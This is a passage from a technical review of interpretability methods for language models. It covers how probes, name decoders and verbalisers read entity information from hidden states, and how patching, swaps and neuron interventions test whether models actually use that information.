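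The experiments of Li and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they also used a frozen language model as its own probe. They gave GPT-2 a sentence and a name from it, added a trained prefix of 200 positions, and had the model choose the entity type. They compared this with ordinary probes, both on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They also ran a control task with random part-of-speech tags:

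| Probe | Entity type, trained GPT-2 | Entity type, random weights | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with a trained prefix | 93.8% | 15.9% | 74.5% | 7.7% |
| Linear probe | 87.8% | 29.8% | 48.8% | 35.8% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 88.4% | 35.9% | 69.6% | 45.7% |

When GPT-2's weights were random, the prefix did no better on entity types than always choosing the most common one. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that prompting learns little on its own. Yet with the trained GPT-2, prompting learned random tags better than either ordinary probe did. A pretrained model with a learned prompt can therefore memorise arbitrary labels well, although a prefix of 200 positions has much more capacity for this than a single task vector.

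Random weights are also a poor control for name decoding. They destroy both the information in the hidden states and the decoder's knowledge, so a failure would not show which loss mattered. A better control keeps the decoder intact and gives it less informative vectors. Morand and colleagues' results for bare embeddings provide such a control, and they suggest that a decoder could reach about half of Phi-2's score just by guessing well from a name's last token.

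Reconstruction is arguably a weaker probe than a linear classifier because the decoder can fill in information that the vector lacks. For example, it can turn "Italian footballer" and a trace of the last few letters into "Roberto Mancini". A linear probe can fill in far less, so its success shows that the information is present in a simple form.

A decoder that can produce many names still needs information about which one is in the sentence. Choosing between four entity types takes at most 2 bits of information, while choosing between 7,820 equally likely entities takes almost 13. Some of this information can come from how common each name is, but the rest must come from the hidden state. A decoder is therefore much less likely to get a rare name right by luck than a probe is to get a type right. This makes reconstruction a stronger test than probing of whether a vector identifies an entity,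 though it gives weaker evidence about how the vector encodes that entity.

### Whether mentions of one entity cluster together

Exact match can't show whether a model separates two entities that share a name. Sakata and colleagues tested this by comparing hidden states with each other instead of decoding them. Their data contain 7,877 entities in about 164,500 sentences, and their five models are GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The method has four steps:

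1. The model reads each sentence twice in a row, and the researchers save the last-token state from the second reading. The state can then reflect words that come after the name.
2. They reduce each vector to 20 numbers with linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the directions that best separate the labelled entities.
3. They average the vectors of each entity and assign every vector to the nearest average. The vectors assigned to the same average form a cluster.
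4. They compute purity, the share of a cluster that belongs to its most common entity, and inverse purity, the share of an entity's vectors that land in its own cluster. These resemble precision and recall.

For example, suppose 10 vectors come from mentions of the country Georgia. Eight of them are in the country's cluster, along with two vectors from mentions of the US state. Purity and inverse purity are both 8/10, and so is the F1 score, which combines them.

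Averaged over difficulty levels, the models' best layers scored 0.8 to 0.9 on ambiguous names and 0.66 to 0.8 on entities with several names. As a baseline, Sakata and colleagues used fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. It scored 0.35 on ambiguous names, where it cannot tell apart entities that share a name, and 0.61 on entities with several names, close to the weakest language model's score.

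Llama 2 7B links names to entities mostly in its layers rather than in its embeddings. The score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at the embeddings to 0.87 at layer 8, where the two Georgias formed separate groups. For entities with several names, it rose from 0.30 to 0.81, then declined in later layers. The F1 score was only about 0.5 for entities with very dissimilar names, such as the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as "Taugrés".

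This is the best evidence so far that models would distinguish the two presidents named Bush, and somewhat weaker evidence that they link "NYC" to "New York City". The scores may be higher than they would be for ordinary reading, because the second pass gives the model the whole sentence.

Sakata and colleagues also conclude that entity information occupies a low-dimensional subspace. With 20 dimensions, Llama 2 7B reached an F1 score of about 0.9 over the full data, only slightly below its score with all 4,096. But they used the entity labels to find these 20 dimensions, so the result does not show that the model itself distinguishes them from the others. fastText scored 0.85 on the same measure, matching GPT-2, because few names in the full data are ambiguous.

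A linear probe trained to predict the entity also reached about 0.9, peaking roughly a fifth of the way through the network. In Phi-2, names were easiest to decode from the middle layers. Hidden states may therefore distinguish an entity before the model can write its name from them, though the difference could also come from the models or methods.

In another experiment, Sakata and colleagues had Llama 2 13B choose between two names for a patched vector, the correct one and that of the entity with the most similar representation. The model chose correctly in at most 74% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. So even when offered the correct name, a language model can fail to use a distinction that a trained probe usually finds.

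### Finding where a name begins and ends

Decoding with context requires the model to find the boundaries of a name. The ToMMeR detector of Morand and colleagues is a probe for these boundaries. For tokens i and j, it computes a matching score from their hidden states in an early layer:

m(i, j) = cos(Qh(i), Kh(j))

Q and K are small trained matrices, and cos is cosine similarity. A high score suggests that the two tokens belong to the same mention. To decide whether tokens i to j form a complete mention, the detector combines five numbers: m(i, j), the highest and lowest scores between token j and the later tokens of the span, and one number each from the hidden states at j and at the next token. The next token matters because the text up to " tower" doesn't determine whether the name continues.

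Morand and colleagues trained the detector on text in which GPT-3.5 had marked entities, and did not train it further for the 13 test collections. Using layer 6 of Llama 3.2 1B, it found 93% of mentions overall, or 88% when every collection counts equally. It found nearly as many using the first layer.

High recall is easier for a detector that proposes many spans, and ToMMeR proposed about four for every annotated mention. Its precision against the annotations was only 23%. Most of the extra spans seem to be legitimate, because the collections leave out nested mentions and many kinds of entity. GPT-4.1 mini accepted about 93% of a sample, and a correction based on human judgements lowered this to 89%.

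Researchers could stop the Entity Lens from producing names for ordinary words by applying it only where the detector, ToMMeR, finds a mention. But ToMMeR would probably skip pronouns such as "her", where a decoded name would be most useful. It found only 42% of mentions in the ACE 2005 dataset, partly because the annotators had marked pronouns, which were unmarked in ToMMeR's training data.

### Known and unknown entities

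Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked in the hidden state for a sign that a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary. Training these networks requires no labels, so Ferrando and colleagues needed labels only to select features. They scored each feature at the last token of the name:

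score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

To find a feature for known entities, they took each feature's lowest score across the four kinds of entity and chose the feature for which this score was highest. They did the same with the signs reversed to find a feature for unknown entities. The best features were in the middle layers. The known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and the unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

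Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the test on 800 held-out entities. When they compared a random known entity with a random unknown one, the known-entity feature was higher for the known entity in 87% of cases, and the unknown-entity feature was higher for the unknown entity in 75%. Greatly strengthening the unknown-entity feature makes the model decline to answer, but they found that the feature's ordinary values account for little of this behaviour.

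A familiarity signal could just reflect odd spelling, since "Joordan" is an unlikely string. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested this in the Polish Bielik models, using the names of real athletes. A measure of how widely activity spreads in the hidden states separated famous from obscure athletes with scores of 0.97 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. It also separated obscure athletes from invented ones, with scores of 0.70 to 0.82, so spelling or the plausibility of a name probably contributes to the signal.

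The signal that probes detect varies between models. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, trained probes on twelve models with 1,440 Polish entities. The probes separated real from invented entities in every model family. Their scores also tracked an entity's popularity in the models adapted to Polish (average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57), but hardly at all in Gemma 4 and Qwen3 (at most 0.11).

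The Entity Lens is least reliable on rare names, so a familiarity probe could warn users when a decoded name is likely to be wrong. But a model can be familiar with an entity and still fail to produce the right facts about it. By the strictest standard in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) gave correct answers for none of 42 well-known entities, and the 11-billion-parameter model did so for 19. Researchers would have to check the probe's warnings against exact-match results on names with known answers.

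### How much static vectors achieve

Even a selective probe might succeed for a less interesting reason than researchers assume. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) showed that linear probes on Llama 2 could predict the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures, and took this as evidence for ingredients of a world model. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis with static vectors, which are fixed for each word or entity and involve no processing of the name.

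Static word vectors such as GloVe summarise which words tend to occur together. Barenholtz averaged them over the words in each name. Wikipedia2Vec also provides a vector for each Wikipedia article, so the country and the US state called Georgia have different ones. The table shows R², the share of the variation that the probe explains, and the median error on held-out items:

| Vectors given to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Error, places | R², year of death | Error, figures |
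|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Probes on averaged word vectors reach 54% to 79% of the R² of probes on Llama 2's hidden states, depending on the property and the word vectors. Probes on entity vectors reach 88% to 98%. Most of the R² can therefore be achieved without a transformer, although probes on Llama 2 locate cities and landmarks much more precisely.

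A probe can also reach a high R² just by identifying the right country. Always predicting that country's average position would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, the correlation between Llama 2's predicted and actual positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the training data, every probe predicted positions there less accurately than a constant guess at the average position. If the probes had been reading coordinates from a real map, their predictions for that continent should have been more accurate.

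These results show that a probe's accuracy alone can't distinguish a map of the world from an association between, say, Bordeaux and French words. Researchers who claim more than association should therefore also report a probe's accuracy on static vectors for the same items. The results don't show that language models lack a map, and Barenholtz doesn't claim that they do. The information in static vectors may well be part of what a language model represents.

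The comparison is more encouraging about identifying entities, since it suggests that Llama 2 often finds the right one. The two Wikipedia2Vec versions come from the same text and training, but R² for latitude rises from 0.61 with averaged word vectors to 0.79 with entity vectors. Much of that gain presumably comes from knowing which entity a name refers to. The entity vectors include this information, whereas Llama 2 has to infer it from the name, and Llama 2 still does better than the entity vectors.

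Name decoding needs the same kind of baseline as probing classifiers do. In Phi-2, averaged token embeddings give about four fifths as many exact matches as the best last-token states, so a high exact-match score alone does not show that the layers have built a representation of the entity.

### Choosing between a probe and a decoded name

| Question about a hidden state | Suitable tool | Necessary check |
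|---|---|---|
| Which entity is it, out of all that the model can name? | Entity Lens | Decode bare embeddings and vectors from unrelated words |
| What type, place or date does it reflect? | Linear probe | Control task and static vectors |
| Do two mentions refer to the same entity? | Clustering or a coreference probe | Ambiguous names and unrelated names for one entity |
| Does the model recognise the name? | Familiarity probe | Obscure real names as well as invented ones |
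| Where does the name begin and end? | Mention detector | Precision as well as recall |

A probe can detect changes in an entity's state that a decoded name would not reveal. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, fine-tuned BART and T5 on text games in which objects change. If a chest contains only a key and the player takes the key, the chest is now empty, though the text doesn't mention this. Even a perfect name decoder would return "chest" both before and after. Their probes correctly predicted every tested fact about an object or pair of objects in 95% to 97% of cases, compared with 74% for a baseline that assumed nothing had changed.

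A probe can only return labels it was trained on. For the last token of "Mandelbrot", a probe for entity type can at best return "person", and a probe trained to choose between known entities must pick someone else if Mandelbrot is not on its list. The Entity Lens can generate the name even if the name was not in its task vector's training data. But it can also generate the wrong name. When it generates "Carlo Mazzone" for "Roberto Mancini", probes for type and nationality could still classify Mancini correctly.

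## Testing whether the model uses the decoded entity

To find out whether the model uses the decoded information, researchers have to change the hidden state and check whether the output changes as expected. A decoded name or a probe's label doesn't show this on its own.

### Recoverable, represented and used

A decoded name can support three different claims:

- The name is recoverable if some decoder can get it from the hidden state.
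- The entity is represented if the model's own later layers can read it there.
- The entity is used if the model's answer to a particular input depends on it.

Whether a name can be recovered depends on the decoder. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that a concept can be present in a hidden state even if a verbaliser never names it.

Gurnee and colleagues found a clear case of information that is recoverable and represented but not used, which they describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They gave a Claude model eight passages that never name their own language, each with several different tasks. For a Spanish passage, the Jacobian lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whatever the task. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the hidden states, using a method explained below:

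| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

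Across the eight passages, answers to questions like the first three changed on nearly every trial, while the last two tasks were largely unaffected. The model must have information about the language to continue in Spanish, but it evidently gets this from something the lens doesn't read. A decoder could therefore correctly return "Spanish" from content that doesn't affect what the model writes next.

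A model can also use information that a decoder fails to find. When Claude continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right column, although the lens showed no numbers. The lens showed numbers only when a question required the character count. Swapping those numbers changed one answer from "46" to "65", but the same kind of swap didn't move the line breaks.

### How much of the text a hidden state retains

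A more basic objection is that a decoded name may reveal only what was in the input. If a hidden state retains the text, a capable decoder can reconstruct it and infer the entity on its own. For example, the decoder could infer Michael Jackson from "the mother of the singer of Thriller" even if the original model had not.

In a strict sense, hidden states do retain the whole text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different texts almost never lead to the same final hidden state at the last token. Their argument has three steps:

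1. The components of a standard transformer are real-analytic functions of its weights, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. For any two texts, the squared distance between their final states is therefore also real-analytic.
2. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which random weights have no chance of hitting. For any two different texts, there are weights that give different states, so the distance can't be zero everywhere.
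3. Training starts from random weights, and a finite number of gradient descent steps has zero probability of moving them into the exceptional set.

The proof assumes smooth activation functions and doesn't cover deliberately constructed weights. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the hidden states of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between the states of two texts was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

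An algorithm called SIPIT recovers a text from its saved hidden states. Starting at the first position, it tries different tokens until one produces the saved hidden state, then moves to the next position. With GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test texts of 20 tokens without error, taking 28 seconds on average.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a slower variant that optimises a continuous input vector before choosing a token. This variant recovered 66.9% of ten-token texts exactly, and 97.5% with more optimisation steps and more candidate tokens. Most errors were in common function words. It recovered content words, which would include names, almost perfectly.

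However, both methods need the hidden state at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues say that a text can in principle be recovered from its last state alone, but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that models are invertible only for realistic inputs. An arbitrary input that reproduces a model's output may not resemble the original input.

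The theorem shows that a hidden state distinguishes the text from every other text, but not that the model can use the difference, which could be a tiny change in one number that no later layer responds to. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe fails, the information is not missing. This is true in their sense, but in that sense "the vector contains the entity" is an almost empty claim. A useful claim has to specify what can read the entity from the vector, ideally including the model's later layers.

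### Whether verbalisers need the hidden state

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested how much verbalisers depend on the input text, using questions about six relations, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. It compared Patchscopes, which decodes a single hidden state, with a verbaliser that was trained on LatentQA data and receives the hidden states of all tokens.

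As a baseline, they gave the same language model just the original text and the question. They also trained separate models on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from hidden states, then had a language model answer from the reconstruction. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages over the six relations were:

| Information available for answering | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original text | 64% |
| All hidden states of a layer, with the trained verbaliser | 64% |
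| Text reconstructed from all hidden states of a layer | 64% |
| One hidden state, with Patchscopes inserting it at every layer in turn | 38% |
| One hidden state, with Patchscopes inserting it at one layer | 10% |
| Text reconstructed from one hidden state | 30% |

The 38% for Patchscopes includes every question for which any of the insertions produces the answer, so the 10% is the fairer comparison with the reconstructed text. By that comparison, reconstructing the text works better than decoding the hidden state directly.

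A hidden state at "United States" might already contain "dollar" as a result of subject enrichment, and a verbaliser could decode it directly. The verbaliser could also recover the country's name and then look up the currency itself. The test can't distinguish between these, so a high score doesn't prove that the verbaliser reconstructs the text, and it is not evidence that the verbaliser reveals the original model's inferences.

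To separate the two, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of invented people, which contained facts the verbaliser had not been trained on. When both the names and the attributes were made up, neither method recovered any attributes. This is a very strict test, because the verbaliser would have had to write invented words that were not in its training data.

A fairer version shuffles ordinary attributes among the people. The verbaliser did poorly here too, and its answers were closer to the attributes a person's name would suggest than to those the model had learned. For someone with an Italian name, for instance, it might answer "pizza" even if the model had learned "sushi".

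In the opposite experiment, Li and colleagues taught the facts only to the verbaliser, not to the model that produced the hidden states. The verbaliser still gave correct attributes in 12% to 45% of cases. Some of these answers could be guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but guessing is unlikely to explain the higher figures.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) responded by testing a more broadly trained verbaliser on their own version of the shuffled data. The text contained only "My name is" and a name. Their verbaliser recovered about 14% of the attributes from open models (about 5% without training) and 35% from Claude Haiku 3.5. Neither the text nor the verbaliser's own knowledge contained these facts, so the improvement probably comes from the hidden states. The low scores may partly reflect how the models stored the facts, since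 the models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes/no questions.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides a better control. The researchers used three copies of a model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. They gave all three the same text and applied a verbaliser trained only on the original model. The verbaliser gave a different answer for each copy, which it could not have done by reconstructing the shared text.

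So verbalisers can reveal information that isn't in the input, but this doesn't show where any particular answer comes from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) still lists reconstruction of the text as a reason these verbalisers are hard to evaluate.

### What this means for one vector without context

The objection matters little for the exact-match scores of Morand and colleagues. Those scores measure whether a hidden state at a name identifies that name, so recovering part of the input is the task. The objection matters more when the Entity Lens returns a name that the text doesn't contain.

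In that case, decoding without context offers some protection. Phi-2 could rarely recover arbitrary three-token sequences this way, so a decoding run is unlikely to reconstruct a whole sentence word for word. But it may not need the exact words, since Li and colleagues achieved 30% from single states, where partial reconstructions were sometimes enough to answer questions. Their reconstruction models had far more training than one task vector, though.

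Unlike a separately trained verbaliser, the Entity Lens uses the same frozen model to produce and decode the hidden state, so decoding can't add facts that the model never learned. But the model can make an inference during decoding that it did not make when it produced the hidden state.

The experiment with secret words suggests a test. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of Phi-2 on texts about an invented institute, naming Marie Curie as the founder in one set and Alan Turing in the other. They would then run both copies on the phrase "the founder of the institute" and use the original Phi-2 to decode the hidden states. If it decoded "Marie Curie" from the first copy and "Alan Turing" from the second, the difference would have to come from the hidden states. This would show that the decoded name reflects what each copy learned, but not that the copy uses it to answer.

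### Removing a direction and patching a state

The simplest test of use is to remove the entity. Suppose v is a direction of length 1 that researchers associate with the Eiffel Tower, perhaps from a probe. They subtract the hidden state's component along v and let the model continue:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

If h · v is 4, subtracting 4v from h leaves a state with no component along v. If the model then fails on questions about the tower but still answers other questions correctly, its answers about the tower probably depended on that component.

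Removing the decoded entity's direction from a hidden state can give misleading results. The model may still answer correctly because another token holds the same information, or it may fail because the change damaged the state in general. Removing an unrelated direction by the same amount helps detect general damage, but not copies of the information at other tokens.

A more specific test is to patch in a state from a run on a text about a second entity. If the state identifies the entity and the model uses that information, the answer should change to the one that fits the second entity. A random disturbance would be unlikely to produce that answer.

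Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, used patching to choose between two hypotheses. In one text, Alice has a daughter Beth, who has a daughter Carol. In the other, Daisy has a daughter Eve, who has a daughter Fiona. They replaced the hidden states at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve", then asked the model about the family.

If the states at "Eve" store her mother's identity, the model should name Daisy as Eve's mother. If they store only Eve's name and her role in the family, Eve should take Beth's place, with Alice as her mother. Gemma 3 27B treated Alice as Eve's mother, and Carol as Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter. Qin and colleagues found similar patterns across 14 kinds of relational problem in all the models that could do the underlying task.

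Name decoding alone could not have settled this question, because a correct decoder would return "Eve" under both hypotheses. The hypotheses differ only in what else the state contains and how the model uses it.

A patched state contains other information besides the entity, such as the topic and position, so if the answer changes, researchers can't be sure that the entity was responsible. In this experiment the two texts had the same structure, which reduces the problem, but most pairs of natural sentences differ in many ways.

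### Swapping one entity for another

Gurnee and colleagues developed a more selective intervention. The Jacobian lens, which estimates how a hidden state affects later output, provides one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the vector for "spider" makes the model more likely to say "spider", now or later. To swap "spider" for "ant", they find the coefficients a and b with which the two vectors best fit the hidden state, then exchange them:

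h′ = h + (b − a)v(spider) + (a − b)v(ant)

If a is 5 and b is 1, the coefficient for "spider" falls to 1 and the one for "ant" rises to 5. The part of the state that isn't a combination of the two vectors stays the same.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When researchers replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" in its hidden states, the model named rugby. Across 14 categories, the new item reached the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials, although it had never been in the top ten before the swap.

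This result is partly built into the method, because the lens vectors are defined as directions that affect what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also computed a vector for each concept without the lens, by taking the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about" the concept and subtracting the average of the same state for 100 other concepts. They then split each concept vector into its best approximation by a sum of 16 lens vectors and the remainder.

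The first part accounts for only 6% to 7% of a typical concept vector's variance, but swapping it moved the target into the top five in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder by the same amount did so in 5%. When Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant lens content fixed in all layers, swapping the remainder had no effect. The remainder therefore seems to affect the model's reports only when later layers convert it into the form the lens reads.

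The Entity Lens decodes the whole hidden state, so the name it produces might come from the large part of the vector that has little effect on the model's reports. Decoding that part and the rest separately would show which one the name comes from.

### Swaps in multi-step questions

Better evidence that the model uses the decoded entity comes from questions where the swapped entity appears in neither the text nor the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's hidden states changes the answer to "6". Gurnee and colleagues tried such swaps on 50 two-step questions. The answer they predicted from the new intermediate entity became the top answer in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

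The vector for "ant" might already contain some of the answer "6", so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate entity took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs.

They also repeated the test with entity vectors that did not come from the lens. For each intermediate entity, they averaged hidden states over prompts that imply it through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all entities. They split these vectors as before, this time using 25 lens vectors:

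| What they swapped, over 90 two-step questions | Predicted answer came first |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 60% |
| Part of the entity vector made up of lens vectors | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens content held fixed | 6% |

The remainder has a larger effect here than in the naming experiment, though again most of that effect seems to pass through the lens content. These are the most direct tests so far of whether a model uses an entity it never writes. They show that Claude models often use such an entity, at least when it has a common one-token name.

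An entity that a model uses should also affect more than one kind of answer. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap, such as France for China, in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. They did the same with months, animals and numbers. The answer expected after the swap ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers, and failures were most common when the original concept was weakly present. This is some evidence that the new vector didn't simply force its own answer, since the strength of the old one should then matter less.

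### Suppressing one neuron

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for individual MLP neurons that each give a model access to one entity. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the hidden state and adds a fixed vector scaled by its response. They call these neurons entity cells, after the idea in neuroscience that a single brain cell might respond to one's grandmother.

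To find the cell for Barack Obama, they ran prompts about different facts, such as his origin and his role, and recorded every neuron's activation at the end of his name. They standardised each activation by its mean and spread on unrelated prompts, then scored the neuron:

score = (average of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

Here z is the standardised activation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron scores highly if it responds strongly and consistently to Obama, whatever the prompt is about. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the highest-scoring neurons for 200 popular entities were in the first six layers.

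Yona and colleagues then multiplied the activation of Obama's cell by −3. The model's recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.123, where 1 is normal, while its recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed their test for such a selective effect.

This intervention removes the neuron's contribution and also adds a strong one in the opposite direction, which could suppress facts about Obama even if the model can normally produce them without the neuron. Setting the activation to zero would better test whether the model depends on the neuron.

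Yona and colleagues also tested the opposite intervention. They replaced the name in a question with "X", set the hidden state there to an average over entities, and activated one cell. For questions that the model could answer with the name present, a correct answer reached the top five 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's cell or none. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, so 63.3% may be somewhat optimistic, but the gap is too large for this to be the main explanation.

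Most misspellings and variants of Obama's name led to the same cell, and acronyms and translations of other names also led to the cells for those names. These cells therefore seem to respond to entities rather than to particular tokens. The effects were less consistent in the other six models, and all the entities were popular, so it is unclear whether models have such cells for the obscure names that the Entity Lens often gets wrong.

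Entity cells would be useful for testing decoders. If activating Obama's cell at "X" makes the model answer questions about Obama, the Entity Lens should return "Barack Obama" for a later hidden state at "X". If it returns another name, it has missed an entity that the model uses.

### Editing a description

When a verbaliser is trained with a reconstructor, researchers can also intervene by editing the description and turning it back into a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a poem that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the next line with "rabbit", and the description of the hidden state at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit.

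They rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". The reconstructor converted both versions to vectors, and they added the rescaled difference Δ to the original state:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

α sets the steering strength. When it was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens, that it may matter more at another layer, or that the reconstruction is imperfect.

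The experiment shows that edited descriptions can steer the model predictably. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned "rabbit", because adding a vector for "mouse" might produce a mouse in any poem. Applying the same difference to a couplet with a different planned rhyme would help separate these explanations.

### A test for names decoded by the Entity Lens

Morand and colleagues switched off components of Phi-2 to study how the model builds an entity's vector. They did not study how later layers use that vector, or test whether changing the decoded entity changes the model's answer.

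A direct test could use the question "The capital of the country where sushi originated is":

1. Decode the hidden state at "originated" without context. Suppose the Entity Lens returns "Japan".
2. Choose a replacement, such as Italy, and record the predicted answer, "Rome", before intervening.
3. Average the hidden states from many prompts that imply Italy through different clues, and do the same for Japan. Varying the clues should average out associations with particular foods or people.
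4. Add the difference between the two averages to the original state: h′ = h + z̄(Italy) − z̄(Japan).
5. Decode h′ to check that the Entity Lens now returns "Italy".
6. Let the model continue from h′ and compare its answer with the prediction.

Steps 5 and 6 can have four combinations of results:

| Decoded name after the swap | Model's answer | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Rome | The model uses the entity that the decoder reads |
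| Italy | Tokyo | The model doesn't use it here, or has another copy |
| Japan | Rome | The model uses information that the decoder misses |
| Japan | Tokyo | The swap was too weak or at the wrong layer |

Researchers should also ask about the country's language, and the answer should change from "Japanese" to "Italian". They should include a question that doesn't depend on the country, such as which grain sushi contains, and the answer should remain "rice". Replacing one average for Japan with another based on different clues should leave all the answers unchanged.

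The test should also include questions where the Entity Lens initially returns the wrong country or no country. If the swap changes the model's answer just as often in those cases, decoding the name correctly doesn't help predict whether the model uses the entity. If the swap changes the answer much more often where the decoder was right, researchers would have a reason to trust decoded names in texts where they can't intervene.
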